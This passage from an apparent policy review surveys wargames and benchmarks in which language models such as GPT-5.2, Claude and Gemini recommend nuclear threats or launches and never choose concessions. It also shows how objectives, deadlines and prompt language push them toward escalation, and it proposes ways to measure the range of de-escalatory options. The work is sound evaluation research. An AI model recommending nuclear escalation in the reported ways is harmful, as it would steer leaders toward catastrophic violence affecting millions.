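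The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a clash between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Players set the firing rules for a new automatic weapon, learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and then recommended a response. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when scenario details changed.

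A third game from 2024 had the opposite result. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, an AI system and a group of people each played the American National Security Council in a conflict over Taiwan. The AI council wanted to minimise confrontation. The human council sent ships through the Chinese blockade under escort and told Beijing that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. But it also decided not to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, which it thought indefensible, so it was not more warlike on every question. The AI's caution had a drawback, because the team playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council. That team consisted of Americans guessing at Chinese behaviour, and the result of a single game may owe a lot to chance.

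In November 2025 the National Security Institute had an off-the-shelf model play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis game. The game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), tested how well software can imitate an opponent, so it provides little evidence of what the same software would recommend to its own side.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The tournament with the most alarming results is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other, two per game, as the leaders of invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

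On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that made it knew that the escalation was unintended.

The menu had 30 moves. Eight were de-escalatory, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to a ceasefire proposal to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from a diplomatic protest to conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each move had a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models were given only the descriptions.

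No model chose any of the eight de-escalatory moves. The mildest choice they made was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of all choices). When a model became less aggressive, it reduced its attacks but made no concessions.

Press accounts of the tournament apply the 95 per cent figure sometimes to nuclear threats and sometimes to nuclear use. Payne reports it for both. In 95 per cent of games, or 20 of 21, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering using them. In the same proportion, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The game without nuclear use must be the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

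The count of nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it includes every move that scores 450 or more, and two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack the enemy's homeland. A model could make one before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. Threats at that level appeared in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed a lesser nuclear move to the top of the scale.

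The scoring gave the models little reason to retreat. After each turn, the side whose move scored higher gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. A state that proposed a ceasefire while its rival attacked immediately lost territory. The scenarios also discouraged retreat. In one, three allies would reconsider their commitments if the model backed down. Another included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations."

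The scoring does not fully explain the models' choices, though. They chose 45 times to return to the starting positions, which scored 0, but never chose a symbolic gesture of restraint, which scored −5 and so would have lost them almost no additional territory. This suggests some aversion to anything described as a concession, perhaps because so much writing on strategy treats concessions as damaging to a state's reputation.

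The game also left out the kind of bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Models could make public statements but had no private channel, and one side's gain was always the other's loss.

Deadlines made a large difference, especially to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and it won six of eight games. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, since the deadline scenarios also included dangers such as a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. But leaders in a crisis nearly always face a deadline, so a test without one could make a model look safer than it would be in use.

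### How well the models predicted each other

An adviser that proposes a peaceful step has to estimate how the other side will respond. Payne tested the models' forecasts by comparing each one with the rival's actual move on the 1,000-point scale. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Rivals tended to act more aggressively than GPT-5.2 forecast, by 43 points, and less aggressively than Gemini forecast, by 55 points. Claude's forecasts had almost no consistent bias.

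These averages are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. All eleven conventional moves, from a formal protest to general mobilisation, lie between 3 and 100, while the next 11 per cent of the scale contains only nuclear signals. Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's actual move counted as accurate, and between 51 and 66 per cent of each model's forecasts met that standard. A forecast of large military exercises (40) would therefore count as accurate if the rival launched a full-scale assault (80), though a leader would consider it wrong.

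The worst errors came late in games with deadlines. In one, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned these into full nuclear war. In another, Gemini noted that its rival's repeated threats might hide a real attack but forecast only another nuclear threat, and that turn also ended in full nuclear war. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts fell at least 200 points below what the rival did. An adviser with GPT-5.2's bias might present a concession as safer than it is, while one with Gemini's might make a reasonable offer look naive.

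Opponents eased off after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, but the opponents were also models, so this does not show that threats fail against people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that such games produce data about language models, not people. The tournament was also small, and it cast the models as leaders, with no person to accept or reject their choices. It shows that models under pressure may never choose a concession, but not how often a model would leave concessions off a list of options for someone else.

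### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an adviser's task by instructing each model to advise on nuclear decisions and recommend one course of action. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis or war. The rest covered arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. Changing the country that received the advice and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

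In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and none of these answers counts as correct.

In their answers about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 per cent of the time (ERNIE, from Baidu) and 23 per cent (GLM, from Zhipu AI). Both of those models are Chinese. Almost all of the nuclear choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random picking would have produced a nuclear choice 40 per cent of the time. The models chose no escalation in 32 to 58 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for random picking. By this measure they look more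 restrained than the players in Payne's tournament, but recommending a nuclear threat in up to a fifth of cases is still not reassuring.

A model's restraint in a crisis did not always extend to other subjects. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it refused to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

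The models' advice varied with the country they were advising. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the adviser served North Korea and 10 per cent when it served the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences may be reasonable, since states such as Pakistan openly threaten early nuclear use. They had no expert answers to compare with the models' answers, so they could not say which differences were errors.

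### Disagreement between runs

The benchmark's other main result is that the same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

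Some disagreement between runs is normal, because the team ran the models at a temperature of 1. If a model gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every question, all five runs would agree on about 44 per cent of questions (0.85⁵), which is close to the benchmark's figure. But at least four runs would agree on about 84 per cent of questions, and the benchmark found only 67 per cent. This suggests that the models answered some questions consistently, while on others the answer depended heavily on chance. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell which sort of question it was.

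The team also calculated a standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between runs, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For escalation, Jensen and colleagues counted two answers as disagreeing only if they fell in different tiers (no escalation, conventional or nuclear). Even under this lenient rule, DeepSeek scored 0.46, while Gemini scored 0.78.

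A model that gives consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. DeepSeek's nuclear advice was largely due to instability, since 78 per cent of it came from prompts on which other runs of the same model recommended something non-nuclear. Lowering the temperature would make a model's runs more alike, but it would mostly hide this uncertainty from the user.

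### What models proposed when they could reject the menu

A fixed menu can force a model to give advice it would not otherwise give. To check for this, Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option to a random tenth of the scenarios, with space for the model to write its own recommendation. Models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control.

The models rarely proposed anything exotic. Most proposals combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, or talks with a tougher response held in reserve. All 14 arms control proposals were for conditional cooperation, although the only listed options were cooperation and refusal. Only one of the 40 proposals across the four subjects included a nuclear element.

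The two experts who had written the scenarios then judged which listed option each proposal most resembled. For 28 of the 40 proposals, at least one expert chose the option the model usually picked from the original menu. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer and four were more forceful. The team concluded that the menus captured most of what the models would recommend.

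That conclusion is fair for measuring how forceful models are, but less fair for judging the options they can supply. In the scenario about the damaged arsenal, the restrained option began "Take no action that might further escalate the conflict". A leader would see a big difference between doing nothing and offering a ceasefire on stated terms, even if both count as "no escalation". The reviewers also matched proposals to their own menu, and the escalation sample came from only eight prompts. Still, the test is the best evidence so far that off-the-shelf models can produce conditional offers when they have room to write them.

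### Games in which models avoided war

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models write their own moves in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, over a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

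League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games depends on the players' objectives, not the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their games also differed from Payne's in both goals and moves, since players had no assigned goals and no menu of moves. But Red could still write its own moves in the third version, and this did not prevent nuclear use.

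The calmest results come from an earlier experiment, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), which gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching the opponent's move and escalating. Negotiating won half a point for certain, matching had a 50 per cent chance of winning one point, and escalating had a 25 per cent chance of winning two. All three were therefore worth half a point on average and differed only in risk. Half of the prompts described the situation as a chance of gain and half as a threat of loss.

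Across three military scenarios in English, models escalated in one of more than 700 answers. Given the same odds in a sports match that their team was losing, they chose the riskiest play 86 per cent of the time, so they were not averse to risk in general. Models were less peaceful in the military scenarios when the prompt described a loss. In a border dispute, negotiation fell from 68 per cent of answers to 25 per cent, and models matched the opponent's move instead.

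Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's experiments. It almost never escalated in the first, but in the second it threatened the enemy's cities or went further in 64 per cent of its games. Its training alone cannot explain the change, because the model was the same in both.

### Goals and scoring

Models recommended nuclear use most strongly in an experiment where a launch carried no risk for the attacker. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made nine models the strategic adviser to a country called Alpha, told them that its leaders expected to win, and asked for one move on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 10 was a nuclear launch, which would destroy Alpha's rival and win the game at once. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.

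GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when Alpha was certain to win without one. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the same model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. The table compares the set-ups.

| Study | Goal or reward | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, 2025 experiment | All moves worth the same on average | One of 3 moves | One escalation in over 700 English answers |
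| League and Dawson, first two versions | Players set their own goals | Free text | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Free text | Nuclear use |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action, with no score | One of 5 options | Nuclear threats in 8–22% of escalation answers, use in under 2% |
| Payne, 2026 tournament | Territory goes to the side with the higher move | One of 30 moves each turn | Nuclear use in 95% of games |
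| Touchent | Win, with no possible retaliation | A level from 0 to 10 | GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of runs |

Models were most violent where the set-up rewarded force or demanded victory. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the goals caused the violence. A cleaner test would keep the model and the crisis fixed and vary only the goal, then only the menu of options. The most direct evidence is the third version of League and Dawson's game, which changed only the goal, but a few runs are not enough to settle the question.

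If goals are the main cause, that is only partly good news, because real leaders have goals too, and many would describe them in much the same way as Red's instructions. An adviser that behaves well until its user asks to settle a dispute on favourable terms would fail in the crises it is meant for.

### Wording and language

Smaller changes also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence describing a threat to the state's survival and another saying that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The nuclear share of DeepSeek's recommendations rose by 8 percentage points, and the shares for GPT-5.2 and GLM each rose by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change. Staff papers in a crisis often contain sentences like these, so a nervous drafter could skew the advice without meaning to.

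The language of the prompt affects some models' advice. In Touchent's game, when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The difference seems to come mainly from the language in which the model reasons. With Alpha far ahead and the prompt in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With no instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs, so adding a sentence with no strategic content more than doubled the rate.

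No language was safe for every model. French prompts lowered Claude's launch rate when Alpha was far ahead but raised that of Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 from 53 to 100 per cent. In Payne's 2025 experiment, models escalated 12 times in the French version of the border dispute and never in the English one. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in all four of Touchent's languages. Language seems to affect the outcome when a model's decision is already close, and even then not reliably.

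Payne also restated the choices from his 2025 study as pure mathematics, with no countries or crises. The two models he tested were then indifferent between the options every time, whether the numbers described gains or losses. The bias appeared only when the choices were worded as a scenario.

### Training texts and human feedback

Panda and Reddie attribute this to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts rarely reach the public record.

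The language results fit this explanation, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses far more on their victims than English writing does. Touchent found that Claude's reasoning mentioned moral costs more often in Japanese than in English, although the prompt contained no moral terms. In the 30 English runs, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But the developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check the explanation directly.

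Training texts also cannot explain why the same model behaves so differently from one game to the next. More plausibly, models learn the arguments for force from these texts, and the goal, scoring or deadline determines whether they use them. Payne's explanation and Panda and Reddie's would then both be partly right.

Later training may make models more restrained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have people rate a model's answers and then train it to produce the kind they prefer. Payne suspects that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat certain. Even then, the model tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as a claim that the method makes models more prone to escalate, but Payne's text does not support that reading. Payne accepts that he cannot prove his hypothesis from outside the company.

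### One recommendation or several options

In all of these experiments, a model picked or wrote one move at a time. A crisis adviser would draft several options for a person to compare, and a model that would choose a nuclear threat as its single move might still include a good ceasefire proposal if asked for five options. It might also describe the ceasefire so vaguely or unattractively that no leader would choose it. None of the studies tested this, and none had a leader make a decision after reading a model's advice.

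The repeated runs in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark give a rough idea of how much variety a user would get by asking again. On 53 per cent of escalation prompts, all five answers stayed in the same tier, so a staff officer who collected them would have seen only restraint, only conventional force or only nuclear options. Gemini, the most consistent model, gave same-tier answers on 76 per cent of prompts. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to find alternatives, although the same consistency makes a model's recommendation easier to trust.

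## Defining de-escalatory options and measuring the range

Developers who want an AI adviser to widen a leader's options need a way to check whether it does. The simplest test, counting the options that do not involve an attack, is too crude because such options can still escalate a crisis. Russia's mobilization in 1914 was not an attack, yet it left other governments with less time and fewer choices, and a leader can use a telephone call to deliver an ultimatum.

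The category "not attacking" covers choices that a leader would see as very different. In February 2026, players in a wargame for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, could escalate, de-escalate, terminate the conflict or persist. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) defines de-escalating as reducing the intensity of a conflict without abandoning one's objectives, and terminating as ceding the issue in dispute. If an adviser labels both options "peaceful", a leader may mistake de-escalation for surrender and reject a safer way of pursuing an aim.

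It is more useful to classify options by how they would work than by their effect on the conflict. Staff can usually tell from the text how an option would work, so they can sort options into families straight away. The expected effect is a forecast that may prove wrong, so they can record it separately.

### Eight families in an invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Norland and Estmark, have a long-running dispute. Estmark has shot down a Norland reconnaissance aircraft and is holding its two crew. The two states disagree about whether the aircraft was in international airspace or had crossed the border. In six hours, Estmark will charge the airmen with spying, and Norland's president has to respond before then. The staff offer ten options: seven strikes on different military targets, two economic penalties and a phone call to Estmark's president.

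The table gives one possible option from each of eight families.

| Family | How it works | Example for Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to gather information | Postpones irreversible steps until the facts are clearer | Announce a 24-hour review of the flight data and keep forces at their present alert |
| Private communication | Lets the two sides exchange facts or terms out of public view | Telephone Estmark's president and offer to compare radar tracks |
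| Third-party mediation | Uses an outsider whose proposals both sides can accept | Ask a neutral government to visit the airmen and carry messages |
| Conditional reciprocal steps | Makes one side's step depend on the other's | Offer a written assurance about flight routes if Estmark frees the crew within two days |
| Announced unilateral restraint | Limits one's own actions in public without waiting for a return | Suspend reconnaissance flights near Estmark for 72 hours and invite a response |
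| Non-military pressure | Raises the other side's costs without armed force | Freeze the foreign accounts of the firms that supply Estmark's air force |
| Show of force | Displays strength or readiness without attacking | Send fighters to escort the next flight outside Estmark's airspace |
| Use of force | Damages or seizes something | Destroy the battery that fired the missile |

The crisis resembles a real one. In July 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft and held its two surviving airmen for almost seven months, until five days after Kennedy took office. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains the note that the American ambassador delivered in Moscow, which welcomed the release and added that flights through Soviet airspace, suspended since May 1960, would not resume. Kennedy repeated this at a news conference,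 according to the American Presidency Project's transcript.

Moscow could present that order as a gain. In the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State*, Washington told its diplomats to say that there were "No US concessions involved" and that the order only continued the existing situation. Both descriptions were defensible, and the United States gave up little because the flights had already stopped. Norland could make a similar offer, but none of the staff's ten options includes one. The precedent has limits, since the release took months and a new president gave both governments an occasion to settle.

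### Sources for the families

Five of the families correspond roughly to categories scholars already use. International Crisis Behavior's *Version 16* (2025), the current release of the standard catalogue of crises, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Its scale of crisis management techniques includes negotiation, mediation, non-military pressure, non-violent military acts and violence. The scale grades each crisis by the highest technique any state used. This works for comparing crises, but a leader can combine several techniques and needs to see them separately.

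The same data provide some evidence that mediation helps. *Mediating International Crises* used them and found that mediated crises more often ended in compromise and agreement. Governments that accept a mediator may already be more willing to settle, which would produce the same pattern. In the paper's experiments with people, mediation also led to more agreements and shorter crises.

Options that use armed force vary a great deal in how much room they leave for a settlement. George (1967), in *Presidential Control of Force*, separated gross military capabilities, meaning everything that the armed forces could do, from usable options, which a president would be willing to order in a particular crisis. Alexander George, a political scientist, drew seven requirements for usable force from accounts of the Cuban missile crisis:

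- the president controls each step
- the action shows determination to achieve the stated aim, and no wider or narrower one
- it works reliably, with small forces and little unintended damage
- it does not push the opponent to escalate at once
- diplomacy can accompany it
- it includes pauses in which the opponent can think
- it does not look like the start of a large war

In George's account, Kennedy's advisers rejected the air strike as an opening move because it met only the first and sixth requirements. The blockade met four and was weak or uncertain on two. George's distinction between a capability and a usable option also applies to diplomacy. Norland's embassy in Estmark is a capability, but it becomes a usable option only when somebody has drafted a message, chosen who will deliver it and decided what to do if no answer comes.

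### Osgood's graduated steps

The families of conditional steps and announced restraint draw most on the work of the American psychologist Charles Osgood. In the early 1960s he proposed a strategy called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other to respond in some form, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the other responds. The next step can be larger if the other side responds; otherwise the steps continue at about the same level of risk.

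Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules for the side that moves first. To protect itself, it keeps its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, keeps enough conventional force to answer an attack, matches the risk of each step to the other side's response so far, and spreads its steps over different places and subjects. To draw a response, it signals a sincere change of policy, announces each step in advance, and invites reciprocation without specifying it so exactly that it sounds like a demand. To prove it means what it promises, it acts on schedule, continues for a considerable time even without a response, and chooses steps the other side can verify.

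Osgood's main evidence was an episode in 1963. On June 10 Kennedy announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the announcement and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Further exchanges followed, and a treaty banned atmospheric tests that summer.

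It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the president knew Osgood's book, but the evidence in Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) is only that Kennedy's papers list a copy that somebody in Michigan had sent him. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), McGeorge Bundy said long afterwards that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. By autumn the exchanges were stalling, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. The episode shows that a rival may answer a conciliatory step, at least in the year after a frightening crisis, but it gives little evidence about whether all ten rules matter.

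Laboratory evidence is more controlled but much further from a crisis. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Their opponent followed one of four programmed strategies. A version of GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move), a deceitful strategy, or a strategy that cooperated half the time. But the tit-for-tat player sent no messages, so GRIT's announcements may explain its advantage.

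Six hours leave no time for a long series of steps. Norland can still apply several of the rules to a single step by making it small and easy to verify, announcing it in advance, and carrying it out on schedule.

### When the same step calms or inflames

If Norland suspends its flights, Estmark's leaders may take this as proof that no attack is coming and delay charging the airmen. Or they may take it as an admission that the aircraft crossed the border, and press the charges with more confidence. Which response is more likely depends on what they feared beforehand and what they want from the trial.

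The effect of a step also depends on the opponent. At one stage of the Livermore game, the American players generally kept up military operations without escalating or easing off. The experts playing China then de-escalated modestly, those playing North Korea carried on as before, and those playing Russia pulled back tactically to regroup. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that no course of action was consistently more successful than the others.

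Combining steps can also change their effect. Osgood warned against mixing threats with conciliation, because each destroys the credibility of the other. George drew nearly the opposite lesson from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy paired a blockade and the threat of more force with a conditional pledge not to invade. They may both be right, since Osgood was writing about a lasting change of policy and George about a single limited demand. Norland's situation is closer to the one George described. Even so, staff who propose suspending flights and sending bombers to the border on the same day should explain which signal they expect Estmark to believe.

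Osgood also favoured public announcements, which bring pressure from world opinion. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, advise states to signal privately first, so that rivals are less likely to dismiss the step as propaganda. Private notice does not guarantee that a rival will reciprocate. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a halt to nuclear tests in a letter to Ronald Reagan in June 1985 and announced his own moratorium the next month, but the United States kept testing.

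A de-escalatory step may be useful even if the other side does not respond. In Bidgood and Revill's report, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps can stabilise a relationship by buying time and signalling that a state does not intend to escalate. However, extra time can favour either side. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, it helped both Washington and Moscow.

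### Measuring the range

The simplest measure is coverage, the number of families with at least one option. The staff's list covers 3 of 8: use of force, non-military pressure and private communication. But coverage gives the single telephone call the same weight as the seven strikes. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) similarly criticizes species counts in ecology for ignoring the balance between common and rare species.

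Ecologists correct for balance with an effective number, which developers can borrow. If p is the share of the options that belong to a given family, then

effective number of families = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over the families present. For the staff's list the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms −p ln p are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.802, and exp(0.802) is about 2.2. The list is therefore as varied as one spread evenly over slightly more than two families. Twelve options spread evenly over six families would score exactly 6.0.

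The formula is one of the Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines as

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

A higher q gives more weight to the dominant types. Setting q to 0 gives coverage, which is 3 here, and setting it to 2 gives 1.9. At q = 1 the general formula divides by zero, but its limit is the effective number above. Setting q to 1 is a sensible default because it favours neither rare nor common types, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains. Developers should choose q before they see any results.

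The next table shows how the two measures respond to changes in the list.

| Option set | Options | Families covered | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's list | 10 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Staff delete five of the strikes | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Staff add two near-copies of the telephone call | 12 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Seven private letters, two offers of mediation and one strike | 10 | 3 | 2.2 |
| A second coder counts two of the strikes as shows of force | 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
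| Two options from each of six families | 12 | 6 | 6.0 |

Staff can raise the effective number by deleting strikes, which gives the president no new choice. Coverage stays at 3 when they do this, so developers should always report the two figures together. Developers should also name the families present and missing, because a list of mostly private letters scores the same as a list of mostly strikes.

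The score cannot exceed the number of options listed, so a page with four options scores at most 4, however good the staff work behind it. Developers should therefore measure the planners' long list and the leader's page separately, which also shows whether options disappeared between them.

### What the numbers leave out

A family may be on the list only because of an option that nobody could carry out in time. If Estmark's president is refusing calls, the staff's list has only nine feasible options from two families, and the effective number falls to 1.7. Staff should calculate both measures once for all the options and once for those that the president could order within six hours.

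Range is also different from quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) combines them by multiplying a diversity score by the average quality of the items. In a crisis, the combined score could hide what is wrong with a list of options. A list that evenly covers six families with an average quality of 0.3 out of 1 would score 1.8, and so would the staff's list with an average quality of 0.8, even though the first needs better options and the second needs more varied ones. It is better to have experts rate the quality of each option and to report those ratings separately from the diversity score.

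Near-copies are harder to handle because effective numbers ignore similarity, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out. The Vendi score tries to account for it. Software turns each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar each pair is. It puts the similarities in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of options and finds the eigenvalues, which show how far the options overlap. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the formula for the effective number works on them too. The score runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to the number of items, when all are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

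The Vendi score can be high even when all the options belong to one family. Ten strikes with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair would score about 5.3. The score is more useful for flagging near-duplicates within a family, such as the second and third versions of the same telephone call, than as a replacement for the families.

All these figures depend on people or software classifying the options consistently. Suppose that two of the seven strikes would hit unmanned radar stations at night, and a second coder calls them shows of force. The two coders then agree on eight of the ten options, and Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.67, near the bottom of the range that researchers usually accept, but the effective number rises from 2.2 to 3.4. Coders would disagree in a similar way about the 1962 blockade, which used warships but could begin without a shot. At least two coders should classify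 each list without knowing who or what wrote it, and developers should publish the figures from both.

The choice of families affects the result even more. Suppose Norland's air force persuaded the developers to split the use of force into three types, and the seven strikes fell into them as three, two and two. The staff's list would then score 4.7 without any change to the options. Developers therefore have to choose the families before testing and keep them fixed.

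### Who writes the objective

An adviser needs a written objective, and its wording affects which options the adviser lists. If the objective is to win the dispute, success for Norland probably means that Estmark frees the airmen and gets nothing in return, so an assurance about flight routes counts as a loss. The objective could instead be to protect four interests at the least risk: the airmen's safe return, the right to fly in international airspace, the confidence of Norland's allies and the avoidance of nuclear war. The assurance then looks attractive because it gives up none of them. The wargame in which a model turned to nuclear weapons after being told to settle a dispute on its terms suggests that the effect of wording can be large.

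The wording about interests is also biased. The phrase "least risk" favours options whose dangers are further in the future, such as a concession that encourages Estmark to shoot down another aircraft next year. If the drafters leave preventing future attacks off the list of interests, the adviser has little reason to consider it.

George argued that only the president can decide what an interest is worth and how much cost and risk it justifies. In September 1950, after a victory in Korea, President Harry Truman's administration widened its aim from defending the South to unifying the country. George thought it did so casually, carried along by events, although no vital American interest required unification. Chinese forces then drove the Americans into a long retreat. In 1962 Kennedy fixed one objective, the removal of the missiles, and made clear that overthrowing Castro was not part of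 it. These are only two cases from one author, but they suggest that a written objective should include what the leader is not trying to achieve and the most risk the leader will accept.

A developer may write the default objective months before the crisis, and a staff officer may add a sentence during it. The leader, or a deputy with clear authority, should approve the objective at the start and again whenever it changes. Leaders can also write a poor objective under pressure, so staff could run the adviser with two objectives and compare the lists. If an option appears on only one list, that suggests the wording of the objective affects which options the adviser offers.

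Including or omitting an instruction to look for peaceful options can bias an AI adviser. The instruction can lead it to pad the list with weak offers or describe them too favorably. Without it, the adviser falls back on the habits of its training texts and users. Buchanan and colleagues found that players were much more familiar with discouraging escalation than with encouraging de-escalation. Leo Keay's simulations, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, included a related requirement that the model explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use in those simulations was usually limited, but Keay reports no comparison without the requirement, so its effect is unknown.

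A fairer instruction would apply only to the search for options, not to their ranking. The adviser would look for a serious option in every family, including the use of force, and give a reason wherever it found none. A general could still object that only two of the eight families involve the armed forces, so an equal search gives them a quarter of the attention. But the search establishes which kinds of action are available, and the president can still ask for more strike options. The general should be able to raise that objection before a crisis, so the people who receive the options must know the list of families and the exact wording of the instruction.

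## Generating a wider range of options

Telling a model to look for a serious option in every family helps only if it can find one. Designers can change how they ask, how often they ask, which models they use and what they give the models to read. Researchers have tested most of these methods on jokes, metaphors and product ideas, and very few on crises. The evidence therefore shows more about how to get varied answers from a model than about whether a president could use the extra options.

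### Free writing

The easiest change is to let the model write its own options instead of picking from a fixed menu. If Norland's staff gave a model thirty moves and none was an offer to compare radar tracks, the model would never suggest it, however many times it was run. A longer menu doesn't help if all the options on it are of one kind. For example, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish method that produces thousands of alternative actions for a mechanized battalion, nearly all of which would count as use of force, and compares them by force ratios, types of attack and defence, and expected rates of advance.

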